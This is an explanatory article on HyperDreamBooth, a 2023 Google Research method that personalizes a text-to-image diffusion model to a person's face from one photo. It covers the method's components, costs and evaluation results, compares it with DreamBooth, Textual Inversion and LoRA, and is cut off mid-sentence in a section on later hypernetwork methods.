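# HyperDreamBooth: Google's 2023 method for personalizing an image generator from one face photo

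## Personalizing an image generator before HyperDreamBooth

HyperDreamBooth adapts an image generator to one person's face using a single photo. The generator is a text-to-image diffusion model, which makes an image to match a written prompt by removing noise step by step. The adaptation takes about 20 seconds, after which the model can draw that person in new scenes and styles, for example as a rock star or a cartoon character. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023), nine researchers at Google Research, described the method in *HyperDreamBooth*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 13 July 2023. They published the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024 and posted a revised preprint on 16 October of that year.

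Personalization means adapting an image generator so that it can put a particular subject into new pictures. DreamBooth, a 2022 method, could already do this, but it took minutes and produced a very large file for each subject. Six of HyperDreamBooth's nine authors had also written DreamBooth, and the later paper is largely an attempt to fix these two problems.

### From prompt to image

The HyperDreamBooth experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open-source model from a family that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models mostly worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Rombach and colleagues ran the diffusion model on a compressed copy of the image instead. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks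 in which an encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

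Training consists of spoiling images and having a network undo the damage. The developers take an image with its caption, encode the image, and add random noise to the latent. A denoising network (a U-Net, after the shape of its diagram) then estimates the noise from the spoiled latent and the caption. Training pushes down the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

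Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the latent after noising to step t, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the U-Net with its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. After training on enough captioned images, the U-Net has learned which kinds of pictures go with which words.

To make a new image, the program runs the process from the noisy end:

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and turns these into the code c.
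2. The program draws a latent that is pure random noise.
3. The U-Net estimates the noise in this latent, given c, and the program removes some of it. It repeats this step, often about 50 times.
4. The decoder turns the cleaned latent into pixels.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which compare each position in the latent with each token of the prompt and mix in information from the tokens that match best. Weight matrices in these layers control both steps, and people who want to personalize the model with little computation usually change them.

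So the user can only describe what they want in the prompt. For a famous person, a name can be enough. Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, collected about 1,500 celebrity names from Wikipedia and tried each one in Stable Diffusion. They kept a name only if the model drew the right person and could also show that person together with other celebrities. Fewer than half of the names, 691, passed. If the model fails on that many celebrities, it is very unlikely to correctly draw someone whose face and name appear together in few or no captioned images.

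Even a careful written description doesn't seem to be enough for a model to reproduce a particular subject. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed people four pictures of an object and asked for a description from which an artist could recreate it, some in at most 12 words and some in at most 30. Images generated from these descriptions didn't capture the object's likeness. The descriptions also made the model worse at following the rest of the prompt, and Gal and colleagues suspect that a long description crowds out the requested setting. They tested objects such as teapots and mugs, and faces are surely harder, since a description like "brown hair, narrow chin, about 35" fits many people and the model could draw any of them.

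### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by training the model to associate a name with the subject. The user supplies three to five photos, which all get the same caption, such as "a [V] dog" or, in the later face work, "a [V] face", where [V] stands for a rare identifier. DreamBooth then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, meaning that it continues training the already trained model on them with the same denoising objective as before. Afterwards, a prompt such as "a [V] face in impressionist style" should produce that particular face.

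For the identifier, Ruiz and colleagues searched the text encoder's vocabulary for rare tokens and used sequences of one to three of them. They avoided English words like "special" because the model would first have to unlearn their meanings. They also avoided random strings like "xxy5syt00" because the encoder may split them into single letters, which the model also has strong associations with.

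The ordinary noun after the identifier lets the model use what it learned about the whole class, such as how a dog looks from behind when all the photos show it from the front. In a test on five subjects, Ruiz and colleagues used an image network named DINO to score how closely generated images resembled the real subject. The score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they captioned a backpack as a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

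DreamBooth changes all of the model's weights, because Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness that way. But a model that trains for long on one person under the caption "a [V] face" may begin to draw that person whenever the prompt mentions a face, an effect they call language drift. The model may also start to produce only the few poses and views that the photos show.

Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning starts, the untouched model generates up to about 1,000 images from the plain prompt "a face". The fine-tuning then mixes these in with the photos:

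L_total = L(photos, "a [V] face") + λ · L(the model's own images, "a face")

Each L is a denoising error of the kind given above, and λ sets the weight of the second term; Ruiz and colleagues used λ = 1. The first term teaches the model to link the rare identifier to the subject, while the second keeps the meaning of the plain word from changing. They fine-tuned Imagen, Google's own image model, on 15 subjects with and without the second term. Images of random members of the class had a similarity score to the subject of 0.664 without the term and 0.493 with it, where lower means less drift. Images meant to show the subject resembled it slightly less with the term, scoring 0.684 instead of 0.712 on the DINO measure, which looks like a fair trade.

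The 30 subjects in the DreamBooth test set were 21 objects and nine pets, with no people. The results therefore don't directly measure how well the method preserves a person's likeness, where viewers notice much smaller errors.

According to Ruiz and colleagues' HyperDreamBooth paper, DreamBooth needs about 1,000 training iterations on Stable Diffusion, which take about 5 minutes, and it changes more than 1 GB of weights for each subject. Both the time and the size may be low estimates. Yuan and colleagues counted 983 million trainable parameters in DreamBooth, which take up nearly 2 GB even at two bytes each, and their own runs took 16 minutes.

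### Textual Inversion

Gal and colleagues published Textual Inversion in the same month as DreamBooth, August 2022, and took nearly the opposite course. They left the model exactly as it was and added a word to its vocabulary. The new word, written S*, needs an embedding like any other token, and the method searches for the embedding v* that makes prompts such as "a photo of S*" reproduce the user's three to five pictures:

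v* = arg min_v E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖² ]

The training objective is the same as before, but the weights θ stay fixed and only the vector v changes. The result takes up little space, at 1,536 numbers in the version that Yuan and colleagues tested. However, finding it took Gal and colleagues 5,000 optimization steps and roughly two hours for each subject.

The advantage of Textual Inversion is that it leaves the model unchanged, so the model forgets nothing. However, the search can only find the closest match among things the model could already draw, and Gal and colleagues concede that the method may capture the "semantic" essence of a subject while missing its precise shape. A user study in the DreamBooth paper is consistent with this limitation. On Stable Diffusion, raters preferred DreamBooth for likeness in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%. For agreement with the prompt,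 the split was 81% to 12%.

Those subjects came with several photos each. With a single photo of a face, both methods did badly in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Textual Inversion tended to copy the photo and leave out much of the prompt. DreamBooth followed the prompt better but drew someone who looked like a different person. A face-recognition network scored its resemblance at 0.05, against 0.30 for Textual Inversion, although human raters put DreamBooth slightly ahead on identity. The exact scores should not carry much weight, since Yuan and colleagues were presenting a rival method and ran these comparisons on synthetic faces. But one photo was probably too little for either method to work well without changes.

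### LoRA

The third technique began with language models. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW is as large as W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to keep W fixed and to write the change as a product of two thin matrices. In the notation of the HyperDreamBooth paper (Hu and colleagues have the letters the other way round), this is

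ΔW = AB

where W has n rows and m columns, A has n rows and r columns, and B has r rows and m columns. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and r is the rank. Fine-tuning adjusts only A and B.

The rank limits how many independent things the change can do. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the change can respond to one pattern in the layer's input, set by B, by pushing the output in one direction, set by A. At rank 4, it has four such pairs of pattern and direction. A higher rank can express more detail but takes more space, since A and B together hold r(n + m) numbers, while the full ΔW holds nm. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 8,000 at rank 4, compared with a million for the full ΔW.

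Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes a model needs when it adapts to a new task have a low rank anyway, so restricting the rank loses little. This held up well for the language model GPT-3, where a rank of one or two sufficed in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. For images, the evidence comes from people trying it in practice. A programmer who goes by cloneofsimo was the first to try LoRA with Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*, the documentation of a widely used software library. The library later added support for combining LoRA with DreamBooth. The combination keeps DreamBooth's captions, identifier and training objective, and differs only in the form of the weight change.

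Ruiz and colleagues report that at rank 1, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each subject needs about 386,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6 MB. This is less than a six-hundredth of DreamBooth's gigabyte, and they report that the approach keeps several of DreamBooth's good properties even at that rank.

### Time and storage per person

Ruiz and colleagues set out to reduce the time it still took to personalize a model and the space needed to store the result. These matter little to a hobbyist with one dog, but they become a problem for a service with many users. The weights for one face are useless for another, so the total time and storage grow in proportion to the number of users.

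For a million users, full DreamBooth models at 1 GB each would fill a petabyte, and training them at five minutes each would take one GPU nine and a half years. Rank-1 LoRA reduces the storage to 1.6 terabytes. It also simplifies serving, since a machine can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap in each user's small matrices. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB with LoRA and about 35 terabytes without it.

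LoRA reduces training time much less than it reduces file size. Hu and colleagues measured training on GPT-3 as about 25% faster, but every new subject still needs its own training run, which starts with no knowledge of that subject. Someone who uploads one photo to get one picture has to wait for the whole run to finish. To reduce both file size and waiting time, Ruiz and colleagues compressed the LoRA weights further and trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to predict them from the photo.

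## How one photo becomes a personalized model

HyperDreamBooth has three parts. The first, Lightweight DreamBooth (LiDB), is a compact format that uses about 30,000 numbers to store the weight change that makes the image model draw one particular person. The second, a hypernetwork, predicts those numbers from a photo. The third, a short fine-tuning run on the same photo, adds detail that the prediction lacks. The developers train the hypernetwork once, on thousands of face photos, so each new user needs only the prediction and the fine-tuning run.

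The hypernetwork depends on the compact format because it needs one output for every weight it predicts. Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* that predicting all the weights of an image model could require an impractically large hypernetwork. Rank-1 LoRA reduces the weight changes to 386,000 numbers per person, and LiDB reduces them by more than another factor of ten.

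### Lightweight DreamBooth

Rank-1 LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as a column A times a row B. Ruiz and colleagues split each of these once more, into a part that training adjusts and a part that it leaves alone:

ΔW = A_aux A_train B_train B_aux

If W has n rows and m columns, then A_aux is n × a, A_train is a × 1, B_train is 1 × b, and B_aux is b × m. The program fills A_aux and B_aux with random vectors at right angles to one another and then freezes them. Training adjusts only A_train and B_train. Ruiz and colleagues set a = 100 and b = 50. (They write that the frozen matrices have orthogonal rows. For A_aux they must mean the columns, because its n rows have only 100 entries each, and no more than 100 such vectors can be at right angles to each other.)

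Take a cross-attention matrix that turns a token's code of 768 numbers into 320 numbers, so that n = 320 and m = 768. B_aux mixes the 768 inputs into 50 random combinations, and B_train weights these and adds them up to a single number. A_train multiplies that number by 100 learned values, which A_aux spreads over the 320 outputs. The layer adds the result to the output of the original matrix W. For this one layer, the three ways of storing the change compare as follows:

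| Form of the change | Calculation | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full ΔW | 320 × 768 | 245,760 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 320 + 768 | 1,088 |
| LiDB | 100 + 50 | 150 |

A larger layer would still need only 150 numbers in LiDB, so the total depends on the number of layers. Ruiz and colleagues change the U-Net's cross-attention layers, its self-attention layers (which compare positions in the latent), and the text encoder. They change about 200 weight matrices in all, which takes about 200 × 150 = 30,000 numbers, or 120 KB at four bytes each.

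Ruiz and colleagues don't state the number of matrices, but their other figures fit the total of 30,000 numbers. They put LiDB at 7.5% of the size of rank-1 LoRA, which gives LiDB about 29,000 numbers, or 193 matrices. In *HyperNet Fields*, Hedlin, Hayat and colleagues (2024) built a later hypernetwork for the same image model and counted 352 "layers" in its rank-1 LoRA. These are probably 176 pairs of thin matrices, which would come to 26,400 numbers in LiDB, or 106 KB, so the 30,000 may be rounded up a little.

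The frozen matrices are much bigger than the trained ones, with 70,400 numbers in the example layer. They don't add to each person's file because everyone shares them, so a service could store one copy for all its users. They have to be shared because the 150 trained numbers produce the right face only when combined with the random matrices used in training.

LiDB is much more restrictive than even rank-1 LoRA. In the example layer, LoRA could choose any row of 768 numbers for B, whereas LiDB has to build B from 50 random rows. On average, those 50 rows can reproduce only 50/768, or 6.5%, of the squared length of any given row. For A the share is 100/320, or 31%. So LiDB usually can't closely match the weights that LoRA would have found. It can work only if many different weight changes produce roughly the same face, so that LiDB is likely to be able to express one of them.

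Ruiz and colleagues report that LiDB keeps a strong likeness and still follows prompts, which they call surprising. However, it's hard to tell how much the compression reduces quality. They chose a and b by experiment but published no scores for other values, and none comparing LiDB with ordinary LoRA trained on the same photo.

Freezing the outer matrices may not be the best choice either. MFaceTech's *HyperDreamBooth* repository, an unofficial re-implementation on GitHub, includes a variant that trains them as well. Its developer reports better results without needing the pre-computed weights or the final fine-tuning, but gives only sample pictures and no measurements, so the evidence is weak. Training the outer matrices need not make each person's file larger, because all users could share the trained matrices just as they share the random ones.

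### The hypernetwork

The hypernetwork consists of an image encoder and a decoder. It takes one face photo and outputs A_train and B_train for every layer that LiDB changes.

The encoder is ViT-H, the "huge" version of a standard vision transformer. It divides the photo into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, the face features f, that describe the face. The decoder is a much smaller transformer with two hidden layers. It takes a sequence containing the face features and one slot for each set of weights it must predict.

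All the slots start at zero, which means no change to the image model. The decoder then computes a correction to each slot, and the corrected values go back in as the input to the next pass:

θ̂_k = T(f, θ̂_{k−1}), with θ̂_0 = 0

Here T is the decoder and θ̂_k is the set of predicted weights after pass k. Trainable linear layers convert the decoder's output into weights of the right size. The encoder runs only once, so each extra pass repeats only the decoder, which is the small part of the network. Ruiz and colleagues don't give the number of passes, but a single pass did only slightly worse in their tests.

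Ruiz and colleagues chose a transformer decoder because the weights in different layers depend on one another. Each layer of the image model works on the output of earlier layers, so the right change to one layer depends on the changes before it. If changing either of two layers would darken the hair, a hypernetwork that predicted each layer separately might change both and make the hair too dark. A transformer decoder can use the current values of all the other slots when it calculates each one, and a positional embedding marks which layer each slot belongs to. The researchers compare this to how a language model handles words that depend on one another in a sentence.

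The argument is plausible, but HyperDreamBooth doesn't compare the decoder with a simpler design. Later researchers have kept the general idea. Hedlin and colleagues used a six-layer transformer with one position for each layer of the target network, and Shrestha and colleagues reused the HyperDreamBooth architecture with a smaller image encoder. Their results are good evidence that the design works, though a simpler one might work too.

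### The training loss

To train the hypernetwork, Ruiz and colleagues first needed examples of correct answers. They made a separate personalized model for every training photo and saved its weights, θ. The hypernetwork then learned from pairs of photos and saved weights by minimizing this loss, as written in Ruiz and colleagues' 2023 preprint:

L(x) = α‖D_θ̂(x + ε, c) − x‖² + β‖θ̂ − θ‖²

The α term measures how well the image model D, using the predicted weights θ̂, recovers the photo x after noise ε is added. This is essentially DreamBooth's denoising error, written in terms of the clean image instead of the noise. The β term measures the distance between the predicted weights and the saved ones. The constants α and β set the balance between the two terms.

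The prompt c is "a [V] face" for every photo in the training set, so [V] doesn't stand for anyone in particular, and only the weights determine whose face appears. The hypernetwork also isn't trained on styles. When a user later asks for "a [V] face in impressionist style", the impressionism has to come from Stable Diffusion's original training, so the weight change must preserve the model's ability to produce it.

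This is probably why training on reconstruction error alone isn't enough. When Hedlin and colleagues trained a hypernetwork that way, the resulting models produced the same image regardless of the prompt. On celebrity faces, these models scored 0.211 for agreement with the prompt (CLIP-T), compared with 0.268 for the group's own training method.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to stop fine-tuning early. In ordinary DreamBooth fine-tuning, more steps keep improving the likeness but make the model worse at following prompts, which they show with the prompt "a person as a top gun pilot". A user can stop that run at a good point, but stopping the hypernetwork's training early doesn't have the same effect on the weights it predicts for each face. Training it to match weights saved from DreamBooth runs that were stopped in time would give it a more moderate target. Ruiz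 and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their design.

Shrestha and colleagues replaced the saved weights with a penalty on the size of the predicted weights, λ‖θ̂‖², which keeps the image model close to its original state. Their score for agreement with the prompt was 0.269 with the penalty and 0.226 without it. Some restraint on the weights therefore seems necessary, but it can take much less computation than the kind HyperDreamBooth uses.

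Hedlin and colleagues also object that measuring the distance to saved weights treats one answer as correct when there are many. Fine-tuning involves chance, so two runs on the same photo can end with different weights that work equally well. For example, if A_train and B_train in LiDB's formula both change sign, their product and every generated image stay the same, but the new weights are far from the old ones. If the saved weights for similar faces had random signs, the prediction with the smallest average error would be close to zero and would barely change the model.

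Starting every run from the same initial values should reduce this problem, although Ruiz and colleagues don't say whether they did this. The reconstruction error also helps, since it is the same for both versions. The hypernetwork's predictions still produce recognizable faces, so the ambiguity can't have prevented it from learning, but it may have made the predictions less accurate.

### 15,000 images or 15,000 people?

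The training photos come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photos. Ruiz and colleagues write in one place that they needed "only 15K identities" and in another that they used "15K images". The figure for identities can't be right, because CelebA-HQ has 30,000 images of only 6,217 people, according to *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (2024).

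The loss uses one set of saved weights per image, which also suggests that the 15,000 figure counts images rather than identities. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the method, *Efficient Subject Consistency For Stable Diffusion*, also describes the training set as 15,000 face images. The same confusion appears in a table in *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022), which lists CelebA-HQ with 30,000 images and 30,000 identities.

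The mistake affects how Ruiz and colleagues compare their method with its rivals. They set their 15,000 "identities" against 100,000 for E4T, which also combines a trained encoder with fine-tuning, and 1.43 million for InstantBooth, which uses no fine-tuning for new subjects. Their hypernetwork trained on at most 6,217 different people, so if the rivals' figures count people, HyperDreamBooth needed even fewer people than the paper claims. If those figures count images, they should be compared with HyperDreamBooth's 15,000 images. Either way, HyperDreamBooth used much less data, though it also needed a fine-tuned set of weights for every image.

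CelebA-HQ has almost five images per person on average, so the training set very likely contained several photos of many celebrities. Because each photo had its own saved weights, the hypernetwork would have had to learn from different target weights for the same face.

The hypernetwork works only for faces because all its training images show faces. A version for dogs would need a new set of dog photos, with saved weights for each. In its summary, DeepLearning.AI asks whether training on more varied images would have let the hypernetwork handle other subjects, but Ruiz and colleagues don't report trying this.

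### Rank-relaxed fine-tuning

The prediction usually gets a person's general appearance right. Ruiz and colleagues report that gender, facial hair, hair colour and skin colour consistently resemble those in the photo, but finer details are missing. The result may look more like a relative than the person in question. They therefore fine-tune the model briefly on the user's photo:

1. The program adds the predicted change to the image model's weights, so that W becomes W + ΔW in each layer.
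2. It attaches a new LoRA change with a rank above 1.
3. It trains this new change for 40 iterations on the one photo, with the prompt "a [V] face" and the reconstruction error as the only loss.

"Rank-relaxed" refers to the higher rank in step 2. Rank 1 suits the hypernetwork because it keeps the number of outputs small. That limit matters less in fine-tuning, where no network has to predict the result. Ruiz and colleagues argue that a higher rank can capture "high-frequency" details of the face, such as fine textures and sharp edges.

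The argument for raising the rank makes sense, but the paper's experiments don't isolate the effect of the rank. They compare results with and without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model has both a higher rank and 40 more iterations of training. Fine-tuning for 40 iterations at rank 1 would have shown how much the higher rank contributes.

The fine-tuning run can be short because it starts from a model that already draws a similar face. A short run probably also protects the model's other abilities. The loss for this step lacks DreamBooth's prior-preservation term, which keeps the meaning of "a face" from changing, and a long run on one photo could easily make the model copy that photo.

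Ruiz and colleagues leave some details open, and MFaceTech's code implements one interpretation. It keeps the predicted rank-1 change, adds a higher-rank change that starts at zero, and merges the two into one LoRA, so fine-tuning starts exactly from the prediction. Fine-tuning takes about 25 steps in this version.

Ruiz and colleagues also leave the size of the final result unclear. The advertised 120 KB covers the 30,000 trained LiDB numbers, which the hypernetwork predicts, but not the change from fine-tuning. They don't give the rank or size of that change, but they describe it as ordinary LoRA, which by their figures takes 1.6 MB at rank 1. At rank 2, the lowest that would count as relaxed, it would take about 3 MB, or 25 times the advertised size. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would halve this. Even if the fine-tuning kept LiDB's frozen matrices, rank 2 would need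 300 numbers per layer instead of 150, and the file would be at least twice as large as advertised.

A service could still keep only 120 KB of weights per person, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the user came back, which means keeping the photo or asking for it again. Ruiz and colleagues achieved both the small file and the full likeness, but they haven't shown that the full likeness can be stored in a file that small.

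### Where the method fails

The *Supplementary Material for HyperDreamBooth* describes three types of failure that can occur when a photo differs from the hypernetwork's training data in lighting, pose or some other way. The training data, CelebA-HQ, consists of carefully selected and aligned pictures of celebrities, so the method could well fail on a badly lit snapshot taken from the side.

Sometimes the hypernetwork gets an attribute wrong, such as eye colour, hair type or gender, and fine-tuning has only 40 iterations to correct the error. In other cases the prediction is reasonable but fine-tuning doesn't capture enough detail, so the generated face resembles the person's but not closely enough. This may be the more serious problem for family portraits, since people notice small errors in faces they know well.

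The remaining type is underfitting in both the hypernetwork and the fine-tuning, which makes the model worse at some styles. This is a little puzzling, because a model that has changed too little should still be good at styles, and overfitting is the more usual reason for a model not to follow the prompt. Perhaps the link between "[V] face" and the person is too weak to preserve the likeness in a strong style, so a request for a cartoon gives either a generic cartoon character or a face with little of the style. Ruiz and colleagues don't explain the mechanism.

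The HyperDreamBooth paper doesn't report how often each failure occurs. It states that the method works equally well across ethnicities and ages, but the only evidence is visual inspection of the results, with no figures for separate groups. A count of errors by group would have been useful, because the paper lists wrong gender as an error and skin colour is one of the attributes the hypernetwork has to predict.

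## What the measurements show about speed, size and likeness

Ruiz and colleagues claim that HyperDreamBooth is 25 times faster than DreamBooth, 125 times faster than Textual Inversion and 10,000 times smaller than a DreamBooth model, with the same quality. It is clearly much faster than both and much smaller than DreamBooth, but the exact ratios depend on what one counts.

### Speed

The factor of 25 compares DreamBooth's roughly 1,000 training iterations with the 40 used in HyperDreamBooth's fine-tuning. The factor of 125 probably also compares iterations, since Gal and colleagues used 5,000 for Textual Inversion. In waiting time, HyperDreamBooth is 15 times faster than DreamBooth, taking 20 seconds instead of 5 minutes.

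At DreamBooth's pace of 0.3 seconds per iteration, 40 iterations would take 12 seconds. The hypernetwork's prediction takes another 2 seconds, according to Hedlin and colleagues, and the remaining 6 of the 20 seconds may be fixed overhead such as loading the models. *Position* (2026), which argues for generating network weights much as models now generate images, still gives the larger ratio, "25×", next to the 20 seconds.

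In *LoFA*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built their own version of HyperDreamBooth on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger image model. Their version took 274 seconds per person, compared with an hour for DreamBooth with LoRA. It was about 13 times as fast, so the relative gain seems to carry over to a larger model, although the 20-second time does not.

### The cost before the first user

The time per user doesn't include computing the saved weights that Ruiz and colleagues needed to train the hypernetwork. At 5 minutes for each of 15,000 photos, this would take one GPU 52 days. Hedlin and colleagues put the time at about 50 days on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Training the hypernetwork itself takes additional time.

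Neither paper calculates when this investment pays off, but a rough estimate is easy. The saved weights cost 15,000 × 300 = 4.5 million seconds of GPU time, and each user saves 300 − 20 = 280 seconds:

4,500,000 / 280 ≈ 16,000 users

The break-even number of users is close to the number of training photos because producing one set of saved weights takes about as long as the method saves for one user. The true number is higher if training the hypernetwork took a long time, and lower if each set of weights took less than 5 minutes to produce.

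For a service with a million users, total GPU time falls from nine and a half years to about nine months, including the time spent producing the saved weights used to train the hypernetwork. A hobbyist would never save enough GPU time to make up for that preparation, and would gain only if someone else trained and shared the hypernetwork. But even the first user benefits from the shorter wait.

### Size

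One gigabyte divided by 120 KB is about 8,300, so the factor of 10,000 is a generous rounding. HyperDreamBooth's file is small for a method that changes the model's weights, but Textual Inversion stores a subject in 1,536 numbers, which take up about 6 KB, a twentieth as much. Changing the weights may not require HyperDreamBooth's 30,000 numbers either. Hedlin and colleagues cite work by Dravid and others that represents personalized DreamBooth models with about 1,000.

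More importantly, the 120 KB figure leaves out the fine-tuning, which the main quality scores depend on. With a rank-2 LoRA of about 3 MB, the result would be about 300 times smaller than a DreamBooth model, which is still a large reduction but far less than 10,000 times.

### Automatic scores for likeness

For their main test, Ruiz and colleagues took 100 people from CelebA-HQ and 30 prompts that changed the style or the setting. They generated 30,000 images for the test, or ten for each combination of person and prompt, and scored them in four ways:

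- Face Rec. compares the generated face with the reference photo using a face-recognition network.
- DINO compares the two images using a general-purpose image network.
- CLIP-I does the same with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions.
- CLIP-T uses CLIP to compare the generated image with the prompt.

Higher scores are better on all four measures. The table combines the main comparison with two further experiments, one in which Ruiz and colleagues shortened DreamBooth's training and one in which they removed parts of their own method.

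| Method | Face Rec. | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperDreamBooth | 0.655 | 0.473 | 0.577 | 0.286 |
| Only one prediction pass | 0.648 | 0.464 | 0.570 | 0.288 |
| Prediction without fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.414 | 0.501 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning without hypernetwork | 0.647 | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.299 |
| DreamBooth, 1,200 iterations | 0.618 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.282 |
| DreamBooth, 400 iterations | 0.615 | 0.323 | 0.431 | 0.313 |
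| DreamBooth, 40 iterations | 0.616 | 0.360 | 0.467 | 0.302 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.623 | 0.289 | 0.472 | 0.277 |

HyperDreamBooth beats full-length DreamBooth and Textual Inversion on every measure, though its lead over DreamBooth on prompt fidelity is only 0.004. DreamBooth was designed for three to five photos but was given only one in this test. The comparison is fair for a user who has only one photo, but it doesn't show that HyperDreamBooth matches DreamBooth trained on five, as a reader might take "the same quality" to mean.

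The choice of test faces may also have given HyperDreamBooth an advantage that DreamBooth didn't have. Hedlin and colleagues, who used the same split between training and test data, describe a test set of 100 images but don't mention keeping all of a person's photos on the same side of the split. Since many celebrities appear in CelebA-HQ more than once, the hypernetwork had probably trained on some of the people in the test set, unless Ruiz and colleagues removed those people's other photos from the training data.

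With training cut to 400 or 40 iterations and a higher learning rate, DreamBooth follows prompts better than after full training because the model forgets less of what it had learned before. But it also learns less about the face, and its DINO score falls from 0.441 to 0.323 and 0.360, respectively. HyperDreamBooth gets a much better likeness from 40 iterations because it starts from the hypernetwork's prediction.

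How much the hypernetwork adds depends on the measure. Without it, the DINO score drops from 0.473 to 0.392, a larger drop than leaving out the fine-tuning causes. The Face Rec. score drops by only 0.008, from 0.655 to 0.647, even though the saved weights used to train the hypernetwork took 50 GPU-days to produce. Fine-tuning alone still beats 1,200 iterations of DreamBooth on this measure.

There is good reason to doubt how well the Face Rec. score measures likeness. All eight scores lie between 0.615 and 0.655, and DreamBooth scores almost the same after 40 iterations as after 1,200. The other measures suggest that the extra 1,160 iterations did improve the likeness, so the Face Rec. score probably barely reflects the difference. Ruiz and colleagues call the metric relatively weak here because face-recognition networks learn from realistic photos, while many of the test images are stylized.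 They ran user studies to compensate.

### What viewers preferred

In a test of likeness, viewers saw a reference photo and two images made from the same prompt, one by HyperDreamBooth and one by a rival method, and chose the face that looked more like the reference. The test covered 25 people and 1,000 pairs of images. Five viewers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. HyperDreamBooth won 64.8% to 23.3% against DreamBooth and 70.6% to 21.6% against Textual Inversion, with the rest undecided.

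These margins are wide, although majority voting exaggerates them. If each viewer independently chose HyperDreamBooth 60% of the time, it would win 68% of the pairs. Viewers still clearly preferred its likenesses when each method worked from a single photo.

The comparison with the encoder-based method E4T was much smaller. It used ten synthetic faces with four prompts each, and viewers judged likeness and style together. E4T's own developers generated its images, so there was no risk that Ruiz and colleagues ran it badly. Viewers preferred HyperDreamBooth by 60.0% to 37.5%, with 2.5% undecided.

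Ruiz and colleagues report a sample of 600 answers, from 15 viewers on each of 40 questions. All three percentages are multiples of one in 40, so they are probably majority votes again: 24 wins for HyperDreamBooth, 15 for E4T and one undecided. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that viewers in general would prefer HyperDreamBooth.

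The automatic scores for E4T are mixed as well. The *Supplementary Material for HyperDreamBooth* compares the methods on ten synthetic faces and 20 style prompts:

| Measure | HyperDreamBooth | E4T |
|---|---|---|
| Face Rec. | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| DINO | 0.528 | 0.634 |
| CLIP-I | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| CLIP-T | 0.284 | 0.280 |

E4T clearly has the best DINO and CLIP-I scores. Ruiz and colleagues argue that these measures favor images that share the reference photo's structure, and that E4T tends to reproduce the photo's pose, face size and realistic look even when the prompt asks for something else. If so, E4T can score well with a realistic image when the user asked for a cartoon.

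The reply is sound. *AnyPhoto* (2026), on generating group photos of particular people, also objects that copying the reference gives the best possible face-recognition score, even if the prompt asks for a new pose or expression. Its main measure therefore compares the generated face with a separate target photo of the same person. But Ruiz and colleagues present HyperDreamBooth's lead over DreamBooth on DINO and CLIP-I as evidence of better likeness, and the objection they raise where a rival scores higher weakens that evidence too.

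The best independent evidence comes from Hao and colleagues, who were testing their own method, LoFA, and so had no stake in whether HyperDreamBooth beat DreamBooth. Their version of HyperDreamBooth scored 0.527 for face similarity, against 0.488 for DreamBooth with LoRA and 0.548 for LoFA. They also showed results for five prompts to 50 people without expertise in image generation, who picked the best image by prompt fidelity and visual quality. Participants chose LoFA 48.0% of the time, HyperDreamBooth 36.8% and DreamBooth 15.2%. HyperDreamBooth therefore also beat DreamBooth when a different research group tested it with a different image model, at least on five prompts.

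### Training a hypernetwork without saved weights

Later researchers have mostly tried to remove HyperDreamBooth's need for saved weights in training and for fine-tuning on each person. Predicting more weights is one way to avoid the fine-tuning. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffLoRA*, argue that HyperDreamBooth needs fine-tuning because LiDB can express too little. Their method predicts full LoRA weights for Stable Diffusion XL in 20 seconds, without fine-tuning, but they trained it on 100,000 saved LoRAs. They measured 1,052 seconds to personalize one model with LoRA and DreamBooth, so making 100,000 at that speed would take more than three GPU-years. LoFA takes 3.7 seconds per person, but it was also trained on saved LoRAs, about 3,000 of them.

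Hedlin and colleagues removed the saved weights instead. Their hypernetwork, HyperNet Fields, takes a photo x and a step number t, and predicts the weights that a DreamBooth run on that photo would have reached after t steps. To train it, they repeat the following:

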